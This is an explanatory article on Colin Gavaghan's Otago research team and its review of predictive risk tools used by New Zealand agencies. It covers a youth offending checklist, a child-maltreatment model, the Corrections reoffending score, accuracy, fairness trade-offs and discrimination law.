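# Colin Gavaghan on predictive risk tools used by New Zealand agencies

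## Who examined the tools, and what they asked

Colin Gavaghan is a legal scholar who studies how law deals with new technologies. From 2017 he led a team at the University of Otago in New Zealand that examined the statistical models government agencies use to make predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or whether a visa application needs a closer look. The team's members said they started out neither for nor against such tools. They asked what an agency should be able to show about a tool before relying on it.

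New Zealand agencies had these models well before the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Department of Corrections has scored offenders by formula for decades. Demand grew with "social investment", a whole-of-government policy dating from 2011 that used official data to find the people early help would benefit most. *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), the main work on government by Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, sets out this history along with the team's concerns and recommendations.

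The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for legal research, funded the project. In January 2017 its *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017) announced a grant of NZ$400,000 for three years' work led by Gavaghan. A later figure for the grant is $432,217. Gavaghan had come from Glasgow in 2009 to take up a chair in law and emerging technologies that the same foundation sponsored. In 2021 he became the first chair of the New Zealand Police's expert panel on emergent technologies. He left New Zealand in 2023 and is now Professor of Digital Futures at Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Colin Gavaghan*.

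The University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019) lists three principal investigators for the project: Gavaghan, for law; Alistair Knott, a computer scientist who had worked on AI for more than twenty years; and James Maclaurin, a philosopher concerned with the ethics of scientific innovation and with turning research into policy. They worked with two other researchers, John Zerilli, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who also trained in law, and Joy Liddicoat, who specialises in human rights and technology. All five signed the 2019 report and no chapter is credited to an individual, so its statements are attributed here to the whole team.

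Gavaghan worried at the outset that these technologies carry a "veneer of objectivity, because people think machines can't be biased", as he told the New Zealand Law Foundation. He pointed out that people set the parameters, and that if a company keeps them secret, a person may find the result harder to challenge than a decision by a judge or a police officer. The first plan went well beyond government and included driverless cars and "AI lawyers". By 2019 the team had narrowed the first phase to predictive models in the public sector and left employment to a second. They started with government because a small country can change how its own departments behave fairly quickly. Gavaghan and colleagues thought regulating the big technology companies was, if anything, more urgent, but that would take years of international negotiation.

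### What a predictive model is

The team defines a predictive model as a tool that guesses an unknown fact from known ones and is built by training on past cases where both are known. The 2019 report gives the example of guessing weight from height. Someone measures a group of people and plots each as a point, with height along the bottom and weight up the side. Linear regression then finds the straight line that comes closest to the points overall. If the line gives 70 kilograms at 170 centimetres and 79 kilograms at 180, the guess for a person of 175 centimetres is 74.5 kilograms, even if nobody of that height was in the original group. The people measured are the training set, height is the input variable, and weight is the outcome variable. Many guesses will be wrong because diet and build also affect weight, and the line is based only on height.

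The unknown fact can be anything that nobody can measure directly at the time, whether or not it lies in the future. Agencies' models use many variables, and where the outcome is a yes or a no, such as reconviction, a variant called logistic regression gives a probability. A neural network, the kind of system most people now associate with AI, also uses known cases to make a guess about a new one, but its training gradually adjusts a very large number of internal weights to reduce the errors on the training set.

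Gavaghan and his colleagues chose "predictive models" over "AI" as their subject because "AI" is hard to define. A House of Lords committee had reported in 2018 that the term has no widely accepted definition. New Zealand's AI Forum had offered one based on "advanced digital technologies", but Gavaghan and his colleagues objected that what people count as advanced depends mostly on what they are used to. Few people can explain how a pocket calculator works, yet hardly anyone wants calculators regulated. An official reading a law about "AI" could not be sure whether it covered a logistic regression from the 1990s. Yet the questions worth asking are the same for that regression as for a neural network: how often it is wrong, whether its errors fall on some groups more than others, and whether anyone can explain the result. The last is much harder to answer for a neural network.

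The question of how often a model is wrong needs two answers, one for false positives, the people it wrongly flags, and one for false negatives, the people it wrongly passes over. The team illustrated the difference with fraud detection, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 benefit claimants are committing fraud, and that a model flags 50 people, 15 of them correctly. It has produced 35 false positives and 5 false negatives. If the model flags people at a lower score, it might flag 120 and catch 19 of the 20. It would then miss only one fraudster, but it would wrongly flag 101 honest people. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 980 of the 1,000 people, more than either of the others, but it would catch no fraud.

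A single accuracy figure can therefore hide most of what matters, and whether to prefer false positives or false negatives is a policy choice. The team suggested that an agency might prefer false positives when offering places on a rehabilitation programme, since the result is that some people get help they did not need. In judging criminal guilt, false negatives are preferred.

### A checklist that changed its purpose

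The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool (YORST), which the New Zealand Police introduced in 2007, is the hardest case for the team's definition of a predictive model. It is a tick-box form rather than a computer model, and covers such things as a young person's education, living situation, friends, family and past offending. The answers carry points, which add up to a risk score. As far as the team knew, people had devised the form by hand, with no automated training on data, so it is not a predictive model by the team's definition. An external review in 2010 found that the factors on the form were reliable indicators of reoffending, and Gavaghan and colleagues thought it well designed for its job of helping to manage the cases of young people at risk.

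The governing National Party then proposed another use for the YORST. On 13 August 2017, a few weeks before a general election, it promised to create a class of "Young Serious Offenders". RNZ's *PM pledges to send young criminals to military camp* (2017) put the class at about 150 people, fifty of whom would go each year to an army-run camp at Waiouru. Those who failed to complete their time there would serve out their sentence in an adult prison, according to RNZ's *Boot camps tried and rejected* (2017). The Equal Justice Project's *Boot Camps for Young Offenders?* (2017) gives the three criteria for the class: an offence with a maximum sentence of fourteen years or more, further serious offending after time in custody, and a YORST score of at least 70 points.

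Public criticism focused on the score. None of the questions is about ethnicity, but several of the answers are proxies for it. Māori youth are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods and to come from families that someone has reported to the child-protection service, so a YORST cut-off seemed likely to send a disproportionate number of Māori to the camps. The form also awards points for what a teenager's family and friends have done. That is reasonable when the score is used to decide who needs support, since a violent home is a good reason to offer help, but using it as a condition for sending someone to a military camp comes close to punishing a child for other people's conduct.

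The 2017 proposal left the questions on the form unchanged but made the consequences of an error more serious. Under case management, a teenager who scores high but would never have offended again gets some attention he didn't need. Under the proposal, he could have been sent to Waiouru, with adult prison as the fallback. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of shift "normative disconnection", where the rules still fit the technology but no longer suit what people are doing with it. The team concluded that a new use of an old tool needs review as much as a new tool does. Police never used the YORST in this way, because National lost office after the election. The "Young Serious Offender" label returned in 2024 in a Cabinet minute that Oranga Tamariki published, *Young Serious Offender Declaration and Military-Style Academies* (2024).

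The example also counts somewhat against the team's own definition. The definition excludes the YORST because of how people built the form, but anyone can compare its scores with later offending, as they could with a trained model's, and it raises the same worries about proxies and fairness. Gavaghan and colleagues conceded that rules aimed only at AI would probably miss the YORST, and wrote that the harm a tool can do should often decide how closely people examine it.

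### The stocktake and the four questions

Until late 2018 nobody outside government had a list of the tools in use. In June and July of that year officials put a standard set of questions to 14 agencies, and in October Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs published the answers, now online as data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment report*. It documented 32 algorithms. Three of the tools that matter most here are in it:

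- Corrections uses a score called RoC*RoI to estimate the probability that an offender will be reconvicted and imprisoned again within five years.
- The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the country's no-fault injury insurance, was bringing in a system that predicts whether a claim would win approval and accepts simple claims without human review.
- Immigration New Zealand already used software that rates the risk of each visa application, which guides how thoroughly an officer verifies it.

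The fourth tool is missing because it never went into service. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues had developed a model to estimate a child's risk of maltreatment, but Anne Tolley, then the minister responsible for the Ministry of Social Development, refused to allow even a trial.

According to the stocktake's opening pages, all of the algorithms sit within policies that "deliver clear public benefit". No agency described a computer making a significant decision against a person without human oversight. These were the agencies' own accounts, though, and some of the later details are less favourable. Only a minority of agencies described a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development. Few reported any regular review once a tool was running, and none of the material they supplied mentioned the views of the people affected. Gavaghan and colleagues later pointed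 out that the stocktake had left out a Corrections tool for predicting sexual reoffending.

In its reply, published by Scoop as *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*, the team called the exercise an excellent initiative. Gavaghan thought it timely, and wondered whether the government should also cover hospitals and schools and encourage companies to disclose their use of algorithms. Maclaurin was more critical, saying that a list "is very different from an audit". He had found almost nothing in the stock-take about how accurate the tools were, what kinds of error they made, or whether the errors affected different groups differently.

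One entry that illustrates his point covers a model the Ministry of Social Development uses to identify school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment. The ministry rates 60 percent of them as "very low" risk and refers the rest to organisations that offer help. According to data.govt.nz, more than 60,000 young people had accepted help from the service since 2012, a third of them through the algorithm. The entry doesn't include how many of those rated "very low" were later out of work for years. These false negatives are the harmful errors for a tool used to offer help, because people who need it aren't referred. According to the 2019 report, agencies should not hold any tool to a lower standard just because it isn't used to punish people.

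Zerilli asked whether human oversight, which the stocktake had praised without defining, meant vetting a tool's design, monitoring its use, or checking every decision. Knott turned the complaints into a procedure. The stocktake had suggested a government centre of excellence, and Knott argued that it should ask the same four questions about every system: how accurate its decisions are, whether there is evidence of bias in relation to particular social groups, whether it can explain its decisions, and whether staff who use it to inform their own decisions have been trained to do so.

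The sections below follow the order of those questions, with one change. Accuracy comes first, on the child-protection model, then bias and the role of staff together, on the Corrections score. Explanation and the chance to challenge a decision come last, on the ACC and immigration tools. By the 2019 report, Gavaghan and colleagues had broadened Knott's question about staff training to ask how to stop the people who use a model from becoming "passive partners" to it.

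The team mostly read statutes, court decisions, agency documents and published research, held workshops in 2017 and 2018 with specialists such as the fairness researcher Sam Corbett-Davies, and talked with government departments, particularly Internal Affairs. Those who commented on drafts included Tim Dare, a philosopher who had helped the Ministry of Social Development write the in-house ethics questionnaire that the 2019 report commends. The team described its chapter on the dangers of these tools as largely a literature review and a summary of talks with overseas experts, and said the chapter did not represent the views or experiences of Māori or of any other part of the public. The team did not rerun any of the models on agency data. To assess accuracy, it depended on what agencies and their researchers had chosen to publish, and in 2019 it found that such information was "not yet readily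 or systematically available".

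## Checking accuracy: the child-protection model

The developers of the model that Anne Tolley turned down published detailed results. Gavaghan's team found it hard to get such results for tools that agencies were already using. The model grew out of a 2011 Green Paper on child protection, in which the government counted 163,000 children, 15 percent of the total, as vulnerable. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2021), a teaching case on the model, lists the complaints behind it: help came too late, agencies did not know what others were doing for the same family, and too much money went on false leads. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) commissioned University of Auckland researchers, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, to find out whether its existing records could be used to identify children at risk. In an October 2012 White Paper, the government promised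 to develop and trial a model, subject to a feasibility study.

### What the model predicted, and how well

*Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) used linked benefit and child-protection records for 57,986 children who were born between January 2003 and June 2006 and had appeared in the benefit system before the age of two. The model gave a child a new score whenever the family started a benefit, moved to a different one or had a change of caregiver. Each of these events began a new "spell", and the children had 103,397 spells between them. The outcome was whether, by the child's fifth birthday, a social worker had substantiated (found enough evidence to confirm) a report of neglect or of physical, sexual or emotional abuse.

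The researchers began with 224 variables, such as the caregiver's age, time spent on a benefit, a partner's criminal record and earlier findings about other children in the family. They fitted a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression, and discarded variables that added little until 132 were left. They thought using ethnicity was risky and reported that it made very little difference to the results. They built the model on a random 70 percent of the data and tested it on the other 30 percent.

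The model's AUC, or "area under the curve", was 0.76. This means that if someone picks at random one spell that ended in a finding of maltreatment and one that did not, the model gives the first the higher score about 76 times in 100. The curve plots the share of affected children the model would catch against the share of unaffected children it would wrongly flag, at every possible cut-off. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared their result to the accuracy of mammograms in women without symptoms.

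Gavaghan and colleagues warned that many fields accept an AUC of 0.7, and that levels of accuracy are often not very high for people or for models. They wanted anyone who reads a score to know roughly how often it is wrong. The AUC can't supply that, because it covers all cut-offs at once and takes no account of how common the outcome is. The hit rates are more useful here. Of the children in the riskiest tenth, 47.8 percent later had a substantiated finding, against 1.7 percent in the safest tenth. That is a large difference, but it also means that slightly more than half of the top group were false positives. Most of the children with findings were somewhere else on the list:

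| Spells flagged | Share of all children on benefits | Share of maltreated children on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Riskiest 20% | 15.9% | 44.0% |
| Riskiest 30% | 26.1% | 59.0% |
| Riskiest 50% | 46.5% | 79.3% |

### What a wrong flag costs

An example with invented numbers shows the errors a ministry would have to weigh. Suppose it scores 10,000 children, of whom 500 will later be maltreated, and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. If 200 of the flagged children are among the 500, the other 800 flags, or four in five, are wrong, and the ministry misses 300 children. Yet a flagged child is still four times as likely as the average child to be maltreated (20 percent against 5 percent). A minister who hears only the error rate or only the relative risk will misjudge how accurate the flags are.

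If a flag brings the offer of a visiting nurse, the 300 false negatives are the worse error, as with the school-leaver service. The ministry then has a reason to lower the cut-off, but the cost stops it. If the nurses prevent one case in ten, they must work with all 1,000 families to prevent 20 cases, or 50 families for each. *Vulnerable children* (2012), the Ministry of Social Development's official summary of the Auckland research, gives the same calculation for the real model. It puts the figure at 27 families for each finding avoided, if the programme went to the riskiest fifth of spells. Gavaghan's team made the general point that an agency can err on the side of generosity only if its tool is accurate enough that the agency can afford the extra cases.

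If a flag leads to an investigation, 800 families come under suspicion for something they haven't done and weren't going to do. That gives the ministry a reason to raise the cut-off, but if it does, it will miss more than 300 children.

MSD also had an ethical review, which favoured offering families help that they were free to refuse. Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, concluded that the model was justified provided the government addressed 17 recommendations. Only senior, trained staff should see the scores, and their training should stress that flagged families have done nothing wrong and that most never will. Doctors and others should keep referring children in the usual way, which gives those with misleadingly low scores another chance of help. Dare compared the model with social workers acting without one, who also miss children and suspect the wrong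 parents. But the review expressly did not assess whether the researchers' claims about accuracy were sound, so its approval depended on someone else checking them.

Vaithianathan and colleagues made the comparison more sharply, citing evidence that statistical methods beat unaided professional judgement in child protection. They argued that a common threshold would reduce the effect of a social worker's preconceptions. Targeting would also lower the cost of preventing each case of maltreatment. A nurse-visiting programme that had cut maltreatment by 46 percent in an earlier trial would cost about £26,000 for each case avoided in the riskiest tenth, against £99,000 if every child on a benefit got it. Those figures assume that the programme would work as well in New Zealand as it had in the trial. The researchers also acknowledged a difficulty with voluntary help, which is whether the agency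 should watch a high-risk family more closely if it declines. Doing so would make the offer much more like an investigation.

### The team's rules for validation

The 2019 report gives a short set of rules for testing any predictive model, not just those used in child protection. Developers should test the model on cases that were not used to build it, because a model can learn chance patterns in its training data, a fault called overfitting. Those cases should resemble the people the agency will use it on. Populations differ between places and change over time, so the agency needs a timetable for retesting the model and new data for retraining it. The agency should also decide which kind of error it would rather make, and publish the test results. The University of Otago (2019) repeated the demand for publication when it announced the report.

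*The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, a February 2019 law journal article by Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues, describes a case in which courts relied on a risk tool without checking that it had been validated. The example comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Courts in Washington DC had used the tool on young offenders since 2004, believing that someone had validated it. When defence lawyers looked into this in 2018, they found a twenty-year-old study and an unpublished master's thesis, neither of which supported the tool.

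The Auckland model does well on the first rule. The researchers calculated its AUC on the 30 percent of the data they had held back. The published hit rates are for the full sample, which includes the cases used to build the model, but Dare gives almost identical figures for the held-back group, so overfitting was probably slight. The model does less well on the second rule. Every child in the data was born between 2003 and 2006, and a random split of old records cannot show how the model will perform on babies born a decade later, after benefit rules and social work practice have changed. Testing that would require scoring new babies and following what happens to them.

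### The study the minister stopped

MSD proposed to do this. In November 2014, two months after the election, officials sent Tolley a briefing on how they would test the model. They planned to score a group of newborns, follow them for two years and see whether the children with high scores came to harm. At the same time, they would draw up guidelines for using the scores in triage. They asked the minister only to note their progress. She wrote beside the description of the study: "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She ordered both strands of work to stop and had the briefing released with her notes on it.

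Tolley understood that officials would withhold help from children they believed to be in danger. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, had a similar impression and told RNZ that no ethics committee in the country would accept it. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, the ministry never intended to withhold help. Dare replied in the press that the children would have received exactly the same services as without a study, and accused Tolley of inflammatory rhetoric.

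Dare was right about the services, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. The study would have given the ministry a list of babies with high scores that it would not otherwise have had, and the ministry would have done nothing about it. The test required the ministry not to act. If a nurse visits a high-scoring family and the child comes to no harm, nobody can tell whether the visit helped or the model was wrong. If social workers watch that family more closely and find something, the model looks right partly because they were watching. The 2019 report makes a related point about retraining, which sometimes requires new data from human judgements that the model has not influenced.

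The ministry had to not act on the scores during the study to learn whether they were good enough to act on, and Tolley found this intolerable. Her objection is strongest if the scores were already reliable, but in 2014 nobody knew whether they were reliable for newborns. The ministry could have saved the records as they stood at each birth and calculated the scores only at the end. That would have tested the same predictions without anyone knowing a baby's score and ignoring it. The study's two years were also too short to check a model that, in its published form, predicts findings up to the age of five.

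In 2015 an MSD manager told RNZ that the ministry did not yet feel ready to use the model for prediction. Vaithianathan said on the same programme that the delay frustrated her, because the earlier anyone works with a family, the less its risk factors pile up. But accuracy was only one of the concerns holding the model back. Tolley told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin in 2021 that she had also disliked how centralised the plan was, and could not imagine officials knocking on a door to tell a family it had a propensity for violence. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry at the time, came to think that staff and the public had needed far more preparation. It was also unclear whether MSD could have helped all the families the model would have flagged.

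### What the records measure

Emily Keddell, a social work lecturer at Otago who was not a member of Gavaghan's team, raises an objection that even a successful trial would not have answered. In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (2016), she argues that substantiated findings are the wrong thing for the model to predict. A substantiated finding records that someone reported a family and that a social worker then confirmed the report, but much abuse is never reported or confirmed. Families on benefits also meet more officials than other families do, so more people are in a position to report them. This is part of the reason the model will treat being on a benefit as a sign of danger.

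The confirming step also varies between offices. In 2014 child-protection staff received 146,657 notifications and substantiated 19,623 findings. The proportion substantiated ranged from 16.2 percent at the Timaru office to 54.1 percent at Taumarunui. Wilson and colleagues built a second version of the model in 2015 from records of all births, and the local office was its fourth strongest predictor. Keddell takes this to suggest that office practice influences the outcome independently of what happens to children. The evidence isn't conclusive, since districts may differ in ways the other variables don't capture, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to families alone.

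Past findings are a further problem. Staff already watch for new babies born to mothers who have had a child removed, and if they remove the new baby too, the agency records another substantiated finding. The model then uses the first finding as a strong predictor of the second, though the two are linked partly because the agency was already watching.

Keddell also reports that accuracy fell in the second version, in which 25.5 percent of children in the riskiest tenth had a finding by age five, against 48 percent in the first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 13 percent of children on benefits had a finding, compared with 5.4 percent of all children. The hit rate would therefore have dropped even if the new model had ranked children just as well. The objection about the records is more serious, because a model that perfectly predicted what social workers would write down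 would have an AUC of 1, however much abuse they had missed. The comparison with mammograms is weaker for the same reason, since a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer and child protection has no equivalent test.

Vaithianathan and colleagues accepted that agencies substantiate only a fraction of maltreatment, but still thought the scores useful for deciding who should get help first. Keddell would rather use the data to direct services to whole neighbourhoods, where a mistake about one family matters less. Yet Keddell thought the cancelled study worth doing, because it could have shown whether the high-scoring babies were already known to services. If they were, the country was short of help for these families, and a better way of finding them would not have fixed the shortage.

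### What Gavaghan's team said about it

The team never published an assessment of this model. *Where did it algo wrong?*, an April 2018 article by Gavaghan, Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli, mentions the proposed MSD study in one sentence, as an earlier controversy, before turning to government tools in general. They presumed that agencies evaluated their models, but found the practice piecemeal, with no standard method and no indication of how often evaluations should be repeated. They feared that enthusiasm for AI would lead departments to buy systems no better than those they had. In the accompanying press release, University of Otago's *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body on AI predictive analytics* (2018), Gavaghan complained that the public learned about such systems mainly from media "exposés". That complaint does not fit the child-protection model well, since the minister released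 the critical document herself and the developers had already published their error rates in a medical journal.

Gavaghan and colleagues discuss the model in the 2019 report's passage on automation complacency, but they confuse it with another tool. They describe software that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline to follow up. Citing the writer Virginia Eubanks, they report that caseworkers felt tempted to change their own estimates of risk to match the software's. They add that Vaithianathan and colleagues developed this tool, that it was originally meant for New Zealand, and that Tolley refused to let anyone trial it. But the paper they cite for this is the 2013 study, whose model used New Zealand benefit records and produced scores when a family's benefit changed, not when someone called a hotline. The two tools share a lead developer,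 but by the team's own rule about populations, the accuracy of one can't be inferred from the accuracy of the other. Eubanks's observations in Pennsylvania are also not evidence about the model that Tolley stopped.

Dare later helped MSD write an ethics questionnaire, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework (PHRaE). Project staff work through it while they design a new use of personal data. It covers the project's purpose, who stands to gain or lose, whether the ministry needs the information at all, and whether the result would discriminate against anyone. Gavaghan and colleagues thought ministries should use tools like it. Staff can find problems early enough to design them out, data scientists and policy analysts have to talk to each other, and there is a record of what they decided.

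The team didn't think the framework was enough without independent oversight. Nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed its results, the public could not see the standards it set, and some harms appear only once a tool is in use. The framework's list of topics includes whether the information behind a decision is correct, which is separate from whether the predictions come true. A ministry could have every benefit record right and still flag 800 families by mistake. The team sketched a future procedure in which an agency would have to submit its answers with an accuracy rating for each model, and would keep assessing the model for as long as it was in use.

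## Checking bias and human control: the Corrections reoffending score

The Department of Corrections has used its reoffending score, RoC*RoI, for more than two decades, long enough to show how staff and courts treat such a score. The name stands for risk of reconviction multiplied by risk of reimprisonment. The score covers five years, starting on release or, for someone on a community sentence, on the day the sentence begins. If a man has an 80 percent chance of another conviction, and half of similar men with a new conviction go to prison, his score is 0.4.

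Peter Johnston, who was in charge of research at Corrections, wrote in *Assessing risk of re-offending* in February 2021 that the department's psychologists developed the score in 1995 with statisticians at the University of Canterbury, and that staff began using it generally in 2001. The developers used the records of people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993 of offences that can lead to prison. Corrections calls a score below 0.3 low risk and a score of 0.7 or more high risk.

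The model uses logistic regression, and nearly all its inputs come from the criminal record. Gavaghan and colleagues list 22 inputs for the reconviction half of the model, most in separate male and female versions. They include time spent out of prison since the age of 13, the gap between the two most recent sentences, the number and seriousness of past offences, and whether the person offended before turning 13. A prisoner cannot change these facts through treatment or courses. The team saw one advantage in this, because people cannot manipulate their scores and can lower them only by committing fewer offences.

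Corrections has used the score at several stages of a sentence. A 2009 departmental report, which the team cites, describes it as part of pre-sentence reports for judges and reports to the Parole Board. The score also helped determine how staff managed each offender, and so who could join a rehabilitation programme. But Johnston wrote in 2021 that Corrections does not report scores to sentencing judges. Practice may have changed in between, though he doesn't mention a change.

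### How accurate the score has been

According to Johnston, a 2004 study found very high correlations between the scores and actual rates of reconviction and reimprisonment, and the score stayed accurate for prisoners into the late 2010s. These results are for groups, and they don't include an AUC or show how many individuals the score got wrong. Even if the score is exactly right about a group who score 0.7, three in ten of them will not go back to prison.

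Over time, the score began to overestimate the risk of prison for people on community sentences. Of every 100 with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the model predicted that 45 would be in prison within five years, but only about half that many were. One cause was the introduction of new community sentences in October 2007, which changed the likelihood of prison for moderately serious offences. The team's rules for validation cover this kind of change. Johnston thought the overestimates had probably caused no injustice, because at worst someone had to finish a programme they didn't need.

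Statisticians at Corrections then recalculated the weights from the five-year histories of about 40,000 people who had left prison or begun a community sentence in 2011. They kept the same variables, about 35 in all, but gave more weight to earlier convictions and the rate of offending, and less to driving and drug offences. The department sent the work to outside reviewers, one of whom, Randolph Grace of the University of Canterbury, reported in 2018 that others could replicate the results and that the predictions were accurate. This was a real external check, although Grace's university had helped to build the original score. Corrections was still bringing in the new version in February 2021, when its data were a decade old.

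### Taking ethnicity out

The first version of the score used ethnicity. The NZ Herald reported that it automatically rated a Māori offender as a higher risk than a non-Māori offender with a similar background and crime. Tom Hemopo, of the Ngāti Kahungunu tribe, objected when Corrections introduced the system, and his superiors warned him that he could be disciplined if he refused to be trained in it. In 2002 he took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori.

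Corrections reviewed the score and found in 2003 that ethnicity was so highly correlated with the other variables that it could set the weight on ethnicity to zero and adjust the other weights without losing accuracy. The Waitangi Tribunal heard the claim in December 2004 and examined the score along with a second tool, an assessment of Māori offenders' "culture-related needs". According to the NZ Herald, Hemopo argued that the tools affected the type and length of sentence Māori received, and that the department had not consulted Māori properly.

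In its October 2005 report, the Tribunal upheld the complaint about consultation, calling the department's failure "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles", but found that nobody had established that the score caused Māori any prejudice. In the Department of Corrections' *Corrections welcomes Waitangi Tribunal decision*, the chief executive, Barry Matthews, said he was pleased that the Tribunal had found no prejudice. His statement goes further than the finding, which was that the evidence was insufficient. The Tribunal also applied Treaty principles, and a court hearing a discrimination case would apply a different test.

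Corrections could drop ethnicity with little loss of accuracy because the other variables made up for it. Those variables must therefore carry much of the same information, which makes them proxies for ethnicity, so dropping it does little to resolve the question of bias. A Māori and a non-Māori offender with identical records now get the same score, but their records often differ. Keddell, who had criticised the child-protection model, wrote in 2018 that "literally every other variable" in the score would over-identify Māori as high risk, and gave age at first offence and number of convictions as examples. Gavaghan and colleagues quote this and find support for it in a 2009 Ministry of Justice report by Bronwyn Morrison. Morrison concluded that offending history, the seriousness of the offence, socioeconomic status and similar factors account for most, but not all, of the differences in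 how the justice system treats ethnic groups.

Whether those proxies are unfair depends partly on how the records came about. If police have stopped and charged Māori more readily than others for the same conduct, Māori will have more convictions, and at younger ages, than their behaviour alone would produce. The score will then rate them as more likely to reoffend partly because of how they were policed. Johnston accepts that this can happen, and notes that the New Zealand Police had recently acknowledged bias in their front-line work. Māori were half of all prisoners but 15 percent of the population in 2017, when the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty by failing to give priority to reducing Māori reoffending.

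Validation can't detect this fault, just as it couldn't detect unreported abuse in child protection. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have both longer records and more reconvictions, so the score will look accurate.

Johnston defends the score by saying that it leaves out ethnicity and "performs very well" in assessing Māori, though he gives no separate figures for them. He adds that the department has invited Māori academics to advise on the risks and monitor the new version. He also argues that judges in New Zealand don't see the scores, so a high score can't bring a harsher sentence that then raises the next score. If the 2009 report was right, though, some judges used to see them. His argument also doesn't cover parole, where he accepts that a high score could make early release less likely. One input is the number of sentences divided by time spent out of prison,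 so a prisoner released later has less time out and, if convicted again, a higher rate.

### Two kinds of fairness

A score can be accurate for Māori and still produce more of one kind of error for them than for other groups. Gavaghan and colleagues explain this using three definitions of a fair model from the fairness researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. The first requires the model to ignore protected characteristics and their proxies. If Keddell is right about the variables, this would leave Corrections almost nothing to predict with. The second is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every group. The third requires equal error rates across groups. For example, people who will not reoffend must be equally likely to be flagged whatever their group.

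An invented example shows how the last two conflict. A model sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups into a high band, where 70 percent reoffend, and a low band, where 20 percent do. Those rates are the same in both groups, so the model is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 600 people, 420 reoffend | 200 people, 140 reoffend |
| Low band | 400 people, 80 reoffend | 800 people, 160 reoffend |
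| Non-reoffenders wrongly placed in the high band | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly placed in the low band | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |

A member of group A who will never reoffend is about four times as likely to be flagged as a similar member of group B. The agency could even out these rates by flagging fewer people in group A. To cut that group's rate from 36 percent to 8.6 percent, it would have to move about 457 of the 600 people in the high band to the low band. But 320 of those 457 people go on to reoffend, so the low band would now have a reoffending rate of 47 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The model would no longer be calibrated, because the same label would mean a different risk of reoffending in each group.

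Two definitions of fairness conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that 42 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk, against 22 percent of white defendants. The company replied that a score of seven meant a reoffending rate of about 60 percent for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. When groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, no score can satisfy both definitions.

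The team recommended that agencies choose the kind of fairness that suits each use. This is difficult for Corrections because it has used one score for several purposes. If a high score makes parole less likely, false positives cause the harm, and in the example they fall mostly on group A. If a high score gives access to a rehabilitation programme, the people who lose out are those who score low but go on to reoffend, and they are mostly in group B. Calibration also has a weakness. A bank could rate everyone in a poor neighbourhood by its average default rate and be perfectly calibrated, while refusing loans to people who would have repaid them.

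### What discrimination law would ask

New Zealand's general discrimination law covers algorithms, although the country has no discrimination law written specifically for them. The Bill of Rights Act 1990 gives everyone the right to be free from discrimination by government on the grounds in the Human Rights Act 1993, which include race, sex and age. Gavaghan and colleagues set out the steps a court would follow under *Ministry of Health v Atkinson*, a 2012 Court of Appeal decision. The court first asks whether people in comparable situations are treated or affected differently on one of those grounds. It then asks whether the difference causes a material disadvantage.

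If so, the government can still try to justify the limit on the right, but it bears the burden of proof. The criteria come from *R v Hansen*, a 2007 Supreme Court case. The measure's purpose must be important enough to justify limiting a right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that purpose. The limit must also be no greater than is reasonably necessary, and it must be in proportion to the importance of the purpose.

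Using ethnicity as an input would fail this test. Protecting the public is clearly an important purpose, but Corrections found in 2003 that it could predict reoffending just as well without ethnicity, so using it can't be necessary. Gavaghan and colleagues conclude more generally that an agency can't justify a discriminatory input that adds no accuracy.

The score still uses gender and age, which are harder to judge. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a score that ignored gender would overstate the danger women pose. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2016, when Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. In New Zealand, a gain in accuracy would help Corrections' case, but the department would also have to show that it couldn't reasonably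 get the same result another way and that the gain was in proportion to the disadvantage. The team thought the outcome was hard to predict because courts had decided few cases under this part of the Bill of Rights Act.

The Human Rights Act also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that doesn't mention a protected group still treats it differently in effect. Keddell's criticism would come under this heading, and setting the ethnicity weight to zero doesn't answer it. Showing indirect discrimination would require comparing scores and errors across thousands of people, but a prisoner sees only one score. The team therefore wanted someone to monitor the outputs continuously, and did not think this could be left to the people affected by the score.

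### The person who can overrule the score

Corrections staff can use a "professional override", which is part of the human oversight that data.govt.nz's stocktake praised. The department's 2009 report, as quoted by Gavaghan and colleagues, describes staff using it when other information suggested that an offender was a higher risk than the official record showed. That would correct only false negatives. Johnston says staff can raise or lower a score, and that they use the override mainly to get people into rehabilitation programmes. They must give sound reasons, usually drawn from other assessments. He doesn't report how often they use it, or how often they lower a score.

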